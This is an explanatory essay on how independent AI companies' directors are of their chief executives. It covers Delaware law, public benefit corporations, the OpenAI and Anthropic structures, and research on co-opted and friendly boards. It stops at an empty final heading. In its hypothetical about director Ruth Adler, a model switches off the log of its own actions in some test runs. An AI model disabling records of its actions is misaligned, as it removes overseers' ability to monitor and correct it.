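# Keeping an AI company's directors independent of its chief executive

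## What a board is for and what independence from the chief executive means

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. The directors appoint a chief executive to run it day to day, set that person's pay, ask for an account of how the company is doing, and replace the chief executive if the answers are bad enough. They can do this only if they are free to conclude that the chief executive is wrong. Friendship, gratitude for the seat or the hope of a later favour may make that harder, and a director is independent of the chief executive when free of such influences. This independence is an old concern of company law, and AI companies have made it more important.

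The best-known case is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman had the job back. Fortune (2023) reported that only one member of the board that dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

### The board's work, and where its information comes from

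Most large American companies, including OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules are the natural starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. It normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present, so a single director cannot decide anything alone.

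Under the governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, boards use this authority to select, monitor and pay the chief executive, plan for a successor and, when necessary, make the change. They also guide strategy, review budgets, and oversee major spending, acquisitions and the company's handling of risk. A charity's board has much the same job with a different goal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. He told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee the officers without managing the organisation themselves, and that they may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

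The board's power to dismiss the chief executive strengthens its other powers. If everyone knows the board will never use it, the board can still ask for a report or object to a budget, but the chief executive has little reason to take either seriously.

Directors have to judge the chief executive, but they also depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. Outside directors, who are neither employees nor managers of the company, learn about the business largely from papers that management has prepared. The OECD notes that they do not typically have the same access to information as managers. It suggests putting them in direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, though *The Delaware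 Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, adds that directors should read such material critically.

Directors also have a right to inspect company records for purposes related to their role. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which revised the state's company law, requires a company that resists to persuade a court that the director's purpose is improper. The legal right is strong, but a director must already suspect something to know which records to ask for. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified at the same trial that OpenAI's structure needed the leadership to keep the board informed, and that the directors had developed "real doubts" about what their chief executive was telling them.

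### Duties, committees and the public benefit corporation

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for the benefit of someone other than oneself. Directors have two. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Because directors owe this loyalty to the corporation, they can breach the duty by being loyal to the chief executive instead.

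Whose interests a board must serve depends on the kind of organisation. Directors of an ordinary company serve the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity serve its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The extent of such a duty is debatable. In the months after Altman's dismissal, the law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that OpenAI's directors could lawfully favour "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the for-profit subsidiary's investors and employees.

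Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form between the ordinary company and the charity. A PBC is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. By contrast, directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only insofar as doing so serves the stockholders' interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

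Outsiders have almost no way to enforce the balancing duty. Members of the public cannot sue over it, and stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Even then, directors have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

Courts also defer to the boards of ordinary companies. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors who approve a risky product launch mainly because the chief executive is an old friend they trust will therefore seldom be held liable, provided they read the papers first. Preventing that kind of deference to the chief executive falls to the people who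 choose the directors.

Boards do part of their work through committees. The nominating committee proposes new directors, and many jurisdictions require or recommend that independent directors make up most or all of it, because a chief executive who picks the candidates is picking his or her own supervisors. A special committee is a temporary group of directors that handles one matter, such as an investigation of the chief executive. After Altman's return, OpenAI (2023) announced that two of its new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened. A committee in Delaware may exercise most of the full board's powers and may have as few as one member, so the choice of members can matter a great deal.

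### Independence on paper and independence from a person

Stock exchanges and companies mostly test independence with a list of disqualifying ties. The lists vary, but they usually include a job with the company, significant payments from it beyond a director's fee, and close family or business ties to its management. A director with none of the listed ties has formal independence. Relationship independence is broader and means having no personal, social, business or career tie to the chief executive that could sway the director's judgment.

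A director can have no ties to a company and still not be independent of its chief executive. Suppose Ruth Adler, a retired software executive, joins the board of an AI company. She has never worked there and has no contract with it, but she has been the chief executive's friend for twenty years, and the two have invested together in a series of start-ups. On a form that covers only her dealings with the company, she can truthfully answer "none" to every question, because her ties are to the chief executive. Then the head of safety tells the board that the chief executive has misled it about a test. If Adler votes for an investigation, she may lose a friend and her place in the next investment.

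Formal independence is still useful because it rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, and an outsider can check it without knowing about directors' social ties. The OECD treats lists of formal criteria as necessary conditions and suggests adding a description of the qualities that make independent judgment likely.

Some definitions are broad enough to cover a friendship like Adler's. Delaware's 2025 revision covers any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity, although it also gives directors of listed companies who pass the exchange's tests a strong presumption in their favour. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of the commercial company's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's own board, which includes Altman, decides whether a director meets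 that standard.

### Loyalty, agreement and money

A director who always votes with the chief executive may be acting out of loyalty or may simply think the chief executive is right. Finding out which requires asking what would lead the director to vote differently.

Suppose Adler's friend, the chief executive, proposes to release a new model in March, and Adler votes in favour. So do an engineer on the board, who has studied the plan and thinks it sound, and a venture capitalist whose fund owns a large block of shares. Their votes don't show how the three directors differ. If testers find a serious flaw in February, the engineer changes sides, while Adler waits to hear what her friend thinks. If the chief executive instead asks for a year's delay, Adler agrees at once. The engineer asks what is wrong with the old plan, and the venture capitalist, who may never have liked the chief executive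 much, starts asking whether the company needs a new one.

Agreeing with the chief executive is not a fault in a director. A board that hired someone to carry out a strategy will agree with that person most of the time, so a run of unanimous votes is weak evidence of anything. Loyalty is a problem because a loyal director keeps agreeing after the reasons for agreeing are gone.

A financial interest in the company is a separate matter from ties to the chief executive, and it can work for or against the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that companies often pay directors in stock to align them with the stockholders. A director with money at stake may be quicker than most to remove a chief executive who is losing it. But when the board considers holding back a profitable product, the same shares give even a director who dislikes the chief executive a reason to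 favour release. Delaware law does not treat share ownership alone as a conflict when a PBC's directors balance the interests they must consider. The two problems also need different remedies, because Adler would still be the chief executive's friend if she sold all her shares, and a board of strangers with large holdings would still want the launch.

In practice, loyalty to a chief executive mixes with financial interest. Foley & Lardner observe that when more than 90% of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, a sale of their shares at a company valuation of $86 billion depended on the outcome. Nobody can say how much of the revolt came from loyalty to him.

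### Why it matters at AI companies

At most companies, a deferential board mainly costs the stockholders money. At a company that builds advanced AI, the directors may have to decide whether to delay or stop a model's release, and the people who bear the risk may own no shares. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, looked at who could make that decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate first judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt the release. The answer for Anthropic was harder to find. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law did not think he had seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly required such decisions to go to the board.

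Outsiders see little of the evidence. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that companies are "not required to make very much public". A Delaware PBC must report to its stockholders every two years on the public benefit it promotes, but its board chooses the standards for measuring that benefit, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI has promised California that it will report publicly every year on progress towards its mission. Neither report has to include the test results behind a particular release.

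Much of the law leaves the decision to release an AI system with the company. When Anthropic announced its trust, it wrote that AI was advancing so fast that laws and norms like those restraining other hazardous industries had not caught up. Where no rule forbids a release, the public relies on the judgment of a handful of directors. It will probably never read their reasoning, but it can at least ask who appointed them.

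At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them. It does so through special voting rights, because it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board they appoint. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the vote on the remaining seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

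In a founder-controlled company, the founder is the controlling stockholder, a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. In Delaware that usually means a majority of the votes, though a third can be enough for someone who also runs the business and has power equivalent to a majority holder's. Holders of a majority can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The directors still owe their duty to the company and all its stockholders, but if the founder is also the chief executive, they depend on the person they supervise for their seats.

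## How loyalty to a chief executive forms and how it weakens oversight

A director who owes the seat to the chief executive has a reason to side with that person, but loyalty can also begin before the appointment or have nothing to do with the seat. The remedy depends on the cause. A ban on consulting contracts, for example, won't prevent loyalty based on friendship, and even a director with no ties may defer to a chief executive who controls the information the board receives.

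### Where loyalty comes from

A chief executive with a say in appointments can get a loyal board without changing anyone's mind, by favouring people who are likely to agree. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means complained in 1932 that managements appointed the committee that gathered stockholders' votes and so could "virtually dictate their own successors" (quoted in Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*). Such an appointment is hard to spot afterwards, because the director's support is sincere and nobody has offered anything for it.

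A director may feel indebted to whoever provided the board seat, and may also worry that the same person could take it away. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) puts directors' median pay at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American listed companies, at $203,380 in 2017. A seat also brings business contacts and can help an executive's own career. Delaware's courts do not treat the appointment itself as grounds for doubting a director's independence. In *Aronson v. Lewis*, the state's Supreme Court remarked that election by the person in control is "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director".

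Friendship makes it personally harder for a director to oppose a chief executive. It also makes the director more likely to believe what the chief executive says, since most people take a friend's word more readily than a stranger's. A shared background can have a similar effect, even between people who have never met. Lin cites work by James Cox and Harry Munsinger on the similar backgrounds of directors and managers. A director who has run a company may think that managers should be free to carry out their plans, and defer to them even when he or she would have chosen differently.

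Lin's main argument is that courts and scholars have paid attention to what a controlling stockholder can take away from a director but have largely overlooked the rewards the stockholder can give later. To see how common such rewards are, Lin examined 88 deals, announced between 2000 and 2014, in which a controlling stockholder bought out a Delaware company's other stockholders. In each deal, a special committee of supposedly independent directors negotiated for the company. Of the 222 directors on these committees, 45 also served at some point as a director or senior executive of another company that the same stockholder controlled or dominated. Twenty-five of them took up such a post after the buyout.

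Paul Meister chaired the committee that negotiated with the financier Ronald Perelman over M&F Worldwide. Three months after the deal closed in 2011, Meister was invited to join the board of another company in which Perelman held 34.2%, and in 2014 he became president of Perelman's own firm. A second committee member, Viet Dinh, joined another Perelman board within a year of the deal. A Delaware court still found Dinh independent, because nobody had shown that the offer came up before the committee approved the deal. That test can detect a bribe, but not the influence on a director who has noticed that people who get on with Perelman are given such positions.

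Lin's figures describe controlling stockholders, which most chief executives are not, and they come only from completed deals, so they cannot show whether directors who refused a deal did worse. They do suggest that rewards depend on how much a person can offer. Of the 15 individuals who had controlled several public companies, 13 had a repeat relationship of this kind with at least one committee member. Lin found only one case among people and families who had controlled a single public company. By the same reasoning, a chief executive with a large portfolio of start-up investments has more to offer a director than one with only a salary.

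Other companies can also reward a director's loyalty. Hermalin and Weisbach note that a director may benefit from a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives, although the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen had argued that directors gain by being known as expert monitors. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) presents a model in which either reputation can help a director, depending on how most other companies are governed. Directors' ambitions then amplify the existing strength or weakness of the system. If the founders of AI companies largely picked one another's directors, directors would benefit more from a reputation for being agreeable.

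Fear of exclusion can keep directors loyal even when they receive no reward. Lin recounts the investor Warren Buffett's description of a "boardroom atmosphere" in which directors are expected to get along. Buffett thought it almost impossible to question an acquisition that the chief executive had endorsed, particularly when the executive's staff and advisers were in the room supporting it. A director who objects anyway risks becoming known as difficult among people who invest together, attend the same conferences and introduce one another to contacts.

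Outside directors also usually rely on management for information, which is the starting point of Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005 working paper). A director who hears about the company mostly from one person will tend to see its problems as that person does. This is closer to dependence than to loyalty, but it can produce the same votes, and it affects directors who are strangers to the chief executive as much as those who are friends.

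### One warning, followed to the vote

These influences could affect a decision by Ruth Adler, the retired software executive whose old friend runs an AI company. Suppose that three weeks before a release, the safety team finds that the new model switched off the log of its own actions in 6 of 200 test runs. The team sends the chief executive a memo recommending a two-month delay. The chief executive's staff cut the memo to half a page in the directors' papers, describing the problem as a known issue with a fix under way.

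A director with no stake in the friendship might ask who wrote the original, what it recommended and whether its author accepts the summary. Adler instead asks whether the fix will be ready in time. The question is sensible, but it assumes the release will go ahead, and the board spends the next half hour on the timetable. The other directors know Adler spent her career in software, so when she seems satisfied, they find it harder to ask something more basic.

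The test result is also ambiguous, because the log may have failed due to a fault in the test equipment. Suppose the result is four times as likely if the model has a serious flaw as if it does not. A director who began with a 30% suspicion of a serious flaw should now put the chance at about 63%. Adler trusted her friend's assurances and began at 5%, so she should now put it at about 17%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Adler may even be right, if her friend's past assurances about safety have proved reliable. But if her confidence comes from twenty years of friendship, it isn't evidence about this model, and she would still need far stronger evidence than her colleague before she agreed to a delay.

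Whether the directors talk without the chief executive now matters a good deal. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model by the economist Vincent Warther in which each director forms a private impression of the management. A director who reveals a bad impression may lose their seat if the others don't share it. Three worried directors can therefore sit silently through a meeting, each believing that the other two are content. A private session would let them discover that they are all worried, provided they trust everyone in it. If they expect Adler to repeat the conversation to her friend, the chief executive, they will be as careful in private as they were in the full meeting.

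By the time of the vote, opposing the release has become a drastic step. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors in 2002 that a formal vote to overrule a chief executive was "tantamount to firing the CEO". Boards more often get their way by persuading the executive beforehand, but Adler's colleagues kept quiet at that stage. The directors approve the release unanimously. The result would have been the same if Adler had stayed out of the vote because of her friendship, since nobody had read the memo or knew that anyone else was worried.

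### How success can buy a friendlier board

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach offered a reason why directors might agree to become less independent. In their model, the existing directors and the chief executive bargain over who sits on the board.

Its main variables are the chief executive's perceived ability, the chief executive's pay, the board's independence, and how hard the board monitors, meaning how much trouble it takes to learn more about the chief executive's ability. Ability here amounts to the profit that the company can expect under that person. The chief executive also enjoys a personal benefit from holding the job, which no contract can transfer. As Adams and colleagues set it out, events happen in this order:

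1. The company does well or badly, and the board revises its estimate of the chief executive's ability.
2. The board either hires a replacement or bargains with the incumbent over pay and over who will sit on the board.
3. The resulting board decides whether to obtain further information about ability, at some cost to itself. A more independent board is more inclined to do so.
4. The board keeps or dismisses the chief executive in light of what it has learned.
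5. The company earns a final profit, which depends on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

A chief executive who gets good results early becomes hard to replace and so gains bargaining power. The chief executive wants higher pay and also a board that monitors less closely, since further information can only increase the risk of dismissal. Directors lose less by giving way on independence. They start with the amount of independence they consider best, so a small reduction loses them very little, while a pay rise costs its full amount from the first dollar.

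Some invented figures illustrate the bargain. Suppose a replacement is expected to earn the company $100 million. An investigation would show that the incumbent is worth either $20 million more or $20 million less than the board's estimate, with equal chances. Directors find investigating unpleasant, which an independent board treats as a cost of $2 million and a friendly board as a cost of $5 million.

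| Estimated worth of incumbent | Value of investigating | Independent board | Friendly board |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | $7.5 million | investigates | investigates |
| $115 million | $2.5 million | investigates | does not |
| $130 million | nothing | does not | does not |

In the middle row, bad news would mean that the incumbent is worth $95 million, so a change would gain $5 million. A one-in-two chance of that gain is worth $2.5 million, which leaves the independent board $0.5 million better off if it investigates. Suppose that keeping the job is worth $6 million to the incumbent, apart from the pay. Avoiding a one-in-two chance of dismissal is then worth $3 million to the incumbent. The board can provide that benefit by raising the incumbent's pay by $3 million, or by accepting friendlier directors and giving up the $0.5 million. Because the second option costs less, the board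 accepts the friendlier directors and no investigation takes place.

The outcome in the bottom row does not require disloyalty. Even the bad result would leave the incumbent worth $110 million, more than any replacement, so the information could not change the decision. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017) make the general point in *Assessing Managerial Ability* that a board gains less from monitoring a chief executive with a strong record. A successful executive therefore faces less scrutiny partly because directors are loyal and partly because monitoring is less useful, and only the loyalty involves the board's independence.

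The effect of the bargaining on oversight depends on how much power each side has. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated an extended model in which the board chooses its level of independence to maximise the joint gain from keeping the chief executive, and the two sides then divide that gain through pay. Most of the gain went to the chief executive in the estimates. If the two sides had equal bargaining power, independence would rise by 56% and monitoring would triple. Studies of actual boards also support several of the 1998 model's predictions, including that independence declines over a chief executive's tenure.

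### The case for a friendly board

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive extracts a friendly board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains why stockholders might choose one. In this model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better when it knows more. The chief executive wants the advice but knows that a well-informed board is also more likely to interfere, and so may prefer to tell a very independent board little.

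The working paper models a single unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth considering. The board sometimes knows this too, but otherwise depends on the chief executive to tell it. Once the board knows which group to consider, its own expertise helps it judge which project is best. The board then tries to take control of the choice, and is more likely to succeed the harder it monitors. If it fails, it advises the chief executive, who decides. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one stockholders want, and also dislikes losing control regardless of which project is chosen.

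Let *I* be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and *b* the value that the chief executive places on staying in control. Let *V* be the uncertainty about the best project when the chief executive decides without useful advice, and *v* the smaller uncertainty that remains after informed advice. If *b* is greater than *v*, the chief executive shares information only as long as

*I* ≤ (*V* − *v*) / [*v* × (*b* − *v*)].

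The numerator is the benefit of better advice. The denominator grows with the value of control, so an executive who cares more about control will share information only with a friendlier board. If *b* is no greater than *v*, the executive shares information with any board, however independent.

This argument supports friendly boards only in some cases. If the chief executive cares little about control, stockholders can have a fully independent board and the executive will still share everything with it. If the executive cares moderately about control, stockholders do best to reduce the board's independence just enough that the executive keeps sharing information. If the executive cares a great deal, the board would have to be so passive to get information that stockholders are usually better off with a fully independent board that the executive tells nothing. The exception is a company whose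 board has almost no chance of learning the facts except from the chief executive.

In the basic model, "friendly" means only that a board is reluctant to take control. Once it has control, it picks the project that is best for stockholders. Adams and Ferreira separately consider directors who share some of the chief executive's own preferences. Such directors have less reason to slant their advice, so they give better advice, but they intervene less often and make worse choices when they do. Adler, who changes her mind when her friend does, is closer to this kind of director than to the reluctant kind.

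Adams and colleagues describe another argument for weak boards, from Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez. A chief executive may do demanding work that makes a project more likely to succeed. If a promising replacement then appears, a strong board can threaten dismissal and force the executive to accept less pay. An executive who expects this has little reason to do the work, so a board too weak to make the threat can sometimes get better results.

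### Which assumptions fit a board that may have to stop a release

Both main models measure success by what stockholders receive and assume the chief executive has a private reason to resist oversight. That reason is plausible at an AI company, and so is the chief executive's bargaining power in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, although that power need not come from profit. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff's threat to leave was enough to make Sam Altman very hard to replace.

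Their treatment of ability fits AI companies less well. Past revenue growth may be good evidence about next year's revenue, but it is poor evidence about whether the next model is dangerous. In the table, investigating the $130 million chief executive is useless because the only decision is whether to dismiss that person. A board that can stop a release can keep an excellent chief executive and still delay the model, so a report on the model's behaviour is useful even if the executive's job is completely safe.

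The argument that little is lost by giving up some independence also depends on who bears the loss. Directors lose little by being slightly less independent than suits them best. But if people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a bad release, they would probably want more independence than the directors do, and even the first small concession would be a real loss to them.

Adams and Ferreira are right to worry that a chief executive will tell a hostile board less. But in their model, the information helps identify which projects deserve attention, and the executive either shares it or withholds it. A safety warning is an argument against a project the executive wants. An executive on good terms with the board could discuss product plans openly and still leave out the safety memo, a possibility the model does not include. The model also omits other employees as a source of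 information. If the safety team can report to the directors without going through the chief executive, the board gains much less from being friendly with the executive.

Patience with a chief executive's mistakes raises a similar difficulty. In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors, discussed by Adams and colleagues, a board may benefit from letting a chief executive pursue a project that is likely to lose money, because the outcome reveals the executive's ability. This is reasonable when the company can absorb the loss, but not when the project is the release of an AI model that could cause serious, irreversible harm.

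Adams and Ferreira also consider countries where one board advises management and another supervises it. They find that when the jobs are separated, the advisers should share the chief executive's preferences, while the supervisors should be fully independent and share the stockholders' preferences. They suggest that on a single board, an audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts, can do the supervising. A committee that can halt a release, such as OpenAI's SSC, has a comparable job, though it also has to consider people who own no shares. On this reasoning, Adler could be a useful adviser to her friend, but she should not sit on that committee. In the model, a chief executive who values control highly tells the advisers everything but tells the supervisors nothing, so the committee would also need its own evidence.

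## What studies of friendly and co-opted boards have found

Economists cannot observe a director's loyalty to the chief executive, so they measure things that may produce it, such as whether the director joined the board after the chief executive took office or went to the same university. They then look at decisions that loyalty should affect, such as whether to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year, how much to pay, and which acquisitions to approve. Most of the studies find weaker supervision on boards with more of these ties. Researchers agree less about whether the ties cause the weaker supervision and whether the company is always worse off.

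### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They assume that the executive had some influence over the appointment and that the director feels some allegiance in return. For each board,

co-option = number of co-opted directors / number of all directors.

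A second version counts years of service instead of seats, because directors who have sat on a board for longer may carry more weight:

tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors / years served by all directors.

Suppose five of a board's eight directors joined after the chief executive and have served a combined ten years, while the other three have served a combined thirty. Co-option is 5/8, or about 0.63, but tenure-weighted co-option is 10/40, or 0.25. The five newer directors could win any vote, although the longer-serving directors may still dominate the discussion. Neither formula accounts for who chose a director, so a newer director whom an activist investor forced onto the board also counts as co-opted.

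Coles and colleagues applied the formulas to companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent and 47% were co-opted. The main estimates compare each company with itself across years, adjusting for its size, the chief executive's time in office, the share of formally independent directors and other features. The standard deviation of co-option, a measure of how much it varied, was 32 percentage points, or about three seats on a ten-seat board.

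| Outcome | One standard deviation more co-option | From no co-option to full |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor stock returns and forced departure | 64% weaker than on an average board | 93% weaker (from average to full) |
| Chief executive's yearly pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 | 22% higher |
| Effect of the stock price on the executive's wealth | 12% smaller, but possibly chance | 38% smaller, but possibly chance |
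| Spending on buildings, equipment and similar assets | 3% higher | 10% higher |

The pay result is hard to explain as a reward for taking more risk, because the executives' wealth depended no more on the stock price than before, and perhaps less. The investment result is less certain, because it disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself.

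For the dismissal result, Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies often present a dismissal as a voluntary exit. That includes chief executives who left for a better job and misses any whom the board sacked at 62. Poor returns were a much weaker predictor of departures when more of the board was co-opted, but the same estimates imply that chief executives with more co-opted boards left before 60 more often, even after bad years. This may be partly mechanical, since co-option builds up while a chief executive is in office and a departure comes at the end.

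Coles and colleagues then divided the formally independent directors into those who had joined before the chief executive and those who had joined afterwards, with about half in each group. Chief executives' departures followed returns more closely, and their pay was lower, where the earlier arrivals held more of the seats. The opposite was true where the later arrivals held more, even though they had passed the same independence tests. Once the estimates accounted for co-option, the overall share of independent directors did little to explain either dismissals or pay.

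These two findings largely overlap, because one group mostly grows as the other shrinks. Over a typical chief executive's years in office, newer directors replace those who hired the executive, but the independent share of the board stays near 69%, so checking only formal independence would not reveal the change.

New directors might also supervise less because they don't yet know the company. Coles and colleagues tested this by controlling for the directors' average length of service, and the results barely changed.

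### Schools, clubs and former employers

A director may have had ties to the chief executive long before joining the board. Coles and colleagues cite Hwang and Kim (2009), who looked for shared backgrounds at the Fortune 100, a list of America's largest companies, between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two things in common from a list that included university, academic subject, military service, home region and industry. By the usual test, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but this fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially tied directors as independent.

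In 2000, ten of the 13 directors of Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, were conventionally independent, but only five of those ten also had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

Companies whose boards passed the stricter test, which also counts social ties, paid their chief executives about $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million. Passing only the usual test made no detectable difference to pay. The extra pay at socially tied boards was also associated with slightly lower profits in later years, so it doesn't look like a fair price for a better chief executive. The evidence that poor returns had less effect on these boards' dismissal decisions was much weaker and could easily be chance. The measure of social ties is also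 rough, since two people from the same region who both studied economics may never have met.

A larger study by David Larcker and colleagues reached similar conclusions about pay, according to *Knowledge at Wharton*, the business school's magazine. The researchers traced connections up to a dozen steps long among 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies. Even having a friend of a friend on the board seemed to raise a chief executive's pay.

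Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, required stronger evidence of contact. They counted a tie if a director and the chief executive worked together elsewhere, shared a former employer, graduated from the same school within a year of each other, or both held active roles in the same club or charity. Among S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007, about 16% of directors had such a tie in a given year. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint connected directors. The researchers measured power mainly by charter provisions that protect management from stockholders.

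Acquisitions offer a good test of supervision, because chief executives often propose them and the board has to approve. When a company's share of connected independent directors rose by one standard deviation, its odds of bidding for another company that year rose by about 15%. After allowing for movements in the market, shares in companies with more connected boards fell by an average of 0.8% over the three days around the announcement of a large bid, while shares in the other bidders rose by 0.15%. The bids from connected boards cost stockholders an average of $473 million, which was $354 million more than the others, partly because companies with connected boards were much larger. The percentage gap is the fairer comparison, but it was only marginally significant, so it could be due to chance.

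By contrast, Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that boardroom ties were associated with fewer acquisitions in a large sample of American companies from 2000 to 2010. The two studies cover heavily overlapping periods, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the companies studied, the definition of a tie or the statistical method. Until someone reconciles the two findings, the claim that friendly boards approve more takeovers is a weak generalisation.

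Bang Dang Nguyen studied dismissals of chief executives in France, where the business elite comes largely from a few selective colleges. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2012), Nguyen found no existing data on who knew whom and compiled it from a French directory of company leaders. In *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, Nguyen reports that chief executives who belonged to the same networks as some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Only 62% of dismissed chief executives found new jobs, and those with connections were more likely to find one and to find a better one.

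A board might keep a connected chief executive because its members know from experience that the person is good at the job. Nguyen's result held after allowing for ability and for what connected directors might know. But ability is hard to measure, and a talented executive would also find a better job after being sacked. The executives' later careers therefore don't show whether the boards acted out of favouritism or good judgment.

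All these measures miss some close relationships. Ruth Adler's friendship with the chief executive would appear in them only if the two also shared something like a school, an employer or a charity. Misclassifying friends and strangers usually makes the effect of friendship look smaller than it is.

### Fraud, dissent and disclosure

A board also has to find out what management would rather hide, and the closest research on this is about fraud. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014) measured the share of a company's top executives and directors who had been appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Where that share was higher, fraud was more common and less likely to be detected, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job after it was discovered. Of the usual safeguards inside and outside the company, only an independent audit committee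 seemed to help.

An early version of the research covered 1996 to 2006. It found that chief executives who had appointed all four of the other top executives were 30% less likely to be fired after the discovery of a fraud than those who had appointed none, CPA Practice Advisor (2013) reported. Those executives have no vote on the dismissal, so the finding suggests that managers as well as directors can protect a chief executive.

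Shared schools, clubs and past employers mattered much less in this study, with mostly insignificant links to detection and to whether the chief executive survived. Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala (2010), in *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, did find a link between ties and fraud in enforcement cases from 2000 to 2006, but the worrying ties were those formed outside work. My guess is that former colleagues may know each other's professional habits well enough to notice when something is wrong, while old friends mainly have a friendship to protect. The difference between kinds of ties is a reason not to combine them all into one score.

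A further problem for all research on fraud is that nobody can count undiscovered frauds. Researchers need a statistical model of those cases to estimate both how often fraud happens and how often it is discovered, and their estimates depend on the model.

Chief executives may also respond to a stricter board by building loyalty elsewhere in the company. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased instead, so ties to directors seem to have substituted for ties to executives.

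Researchers can almost never observe how an individual director voted, because boards in most countries keep that private. Chinese listed companies, however, have to publish their independent directors' objections. Using these records, Ma and Khanna found that directors were more likely to object publicly once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. Objections also tended to come shortly before the director or the chair departed. When the chair leaves, the director loses that tie but remains at the same company with the same formal status, so the change in dissent is unusually direct evidence of the tie's effect. But trouble at the company may have both driven out the chair and given the directors something to object to. The study also measures ties to the board chair, who in China may or may not run the company.

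Rose and colleagues avoided such problems by running an experiment. They asked experienced directors how far a fictional company should cut research spending when a cut would help the chief executive earn a bonus. Directors who were told that the chief executive was a friend were more willing to cut. They were more willing still when the friendship would be publicly disclosed, perhaps because a director who has declared a conflict feels less need to guard against it. The decision had no real consequences, so the size of the effect means little outside the experiment, but its direction is evidence against relying on disclosure to deal with friendships.

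### Friendly boards that seem to do better

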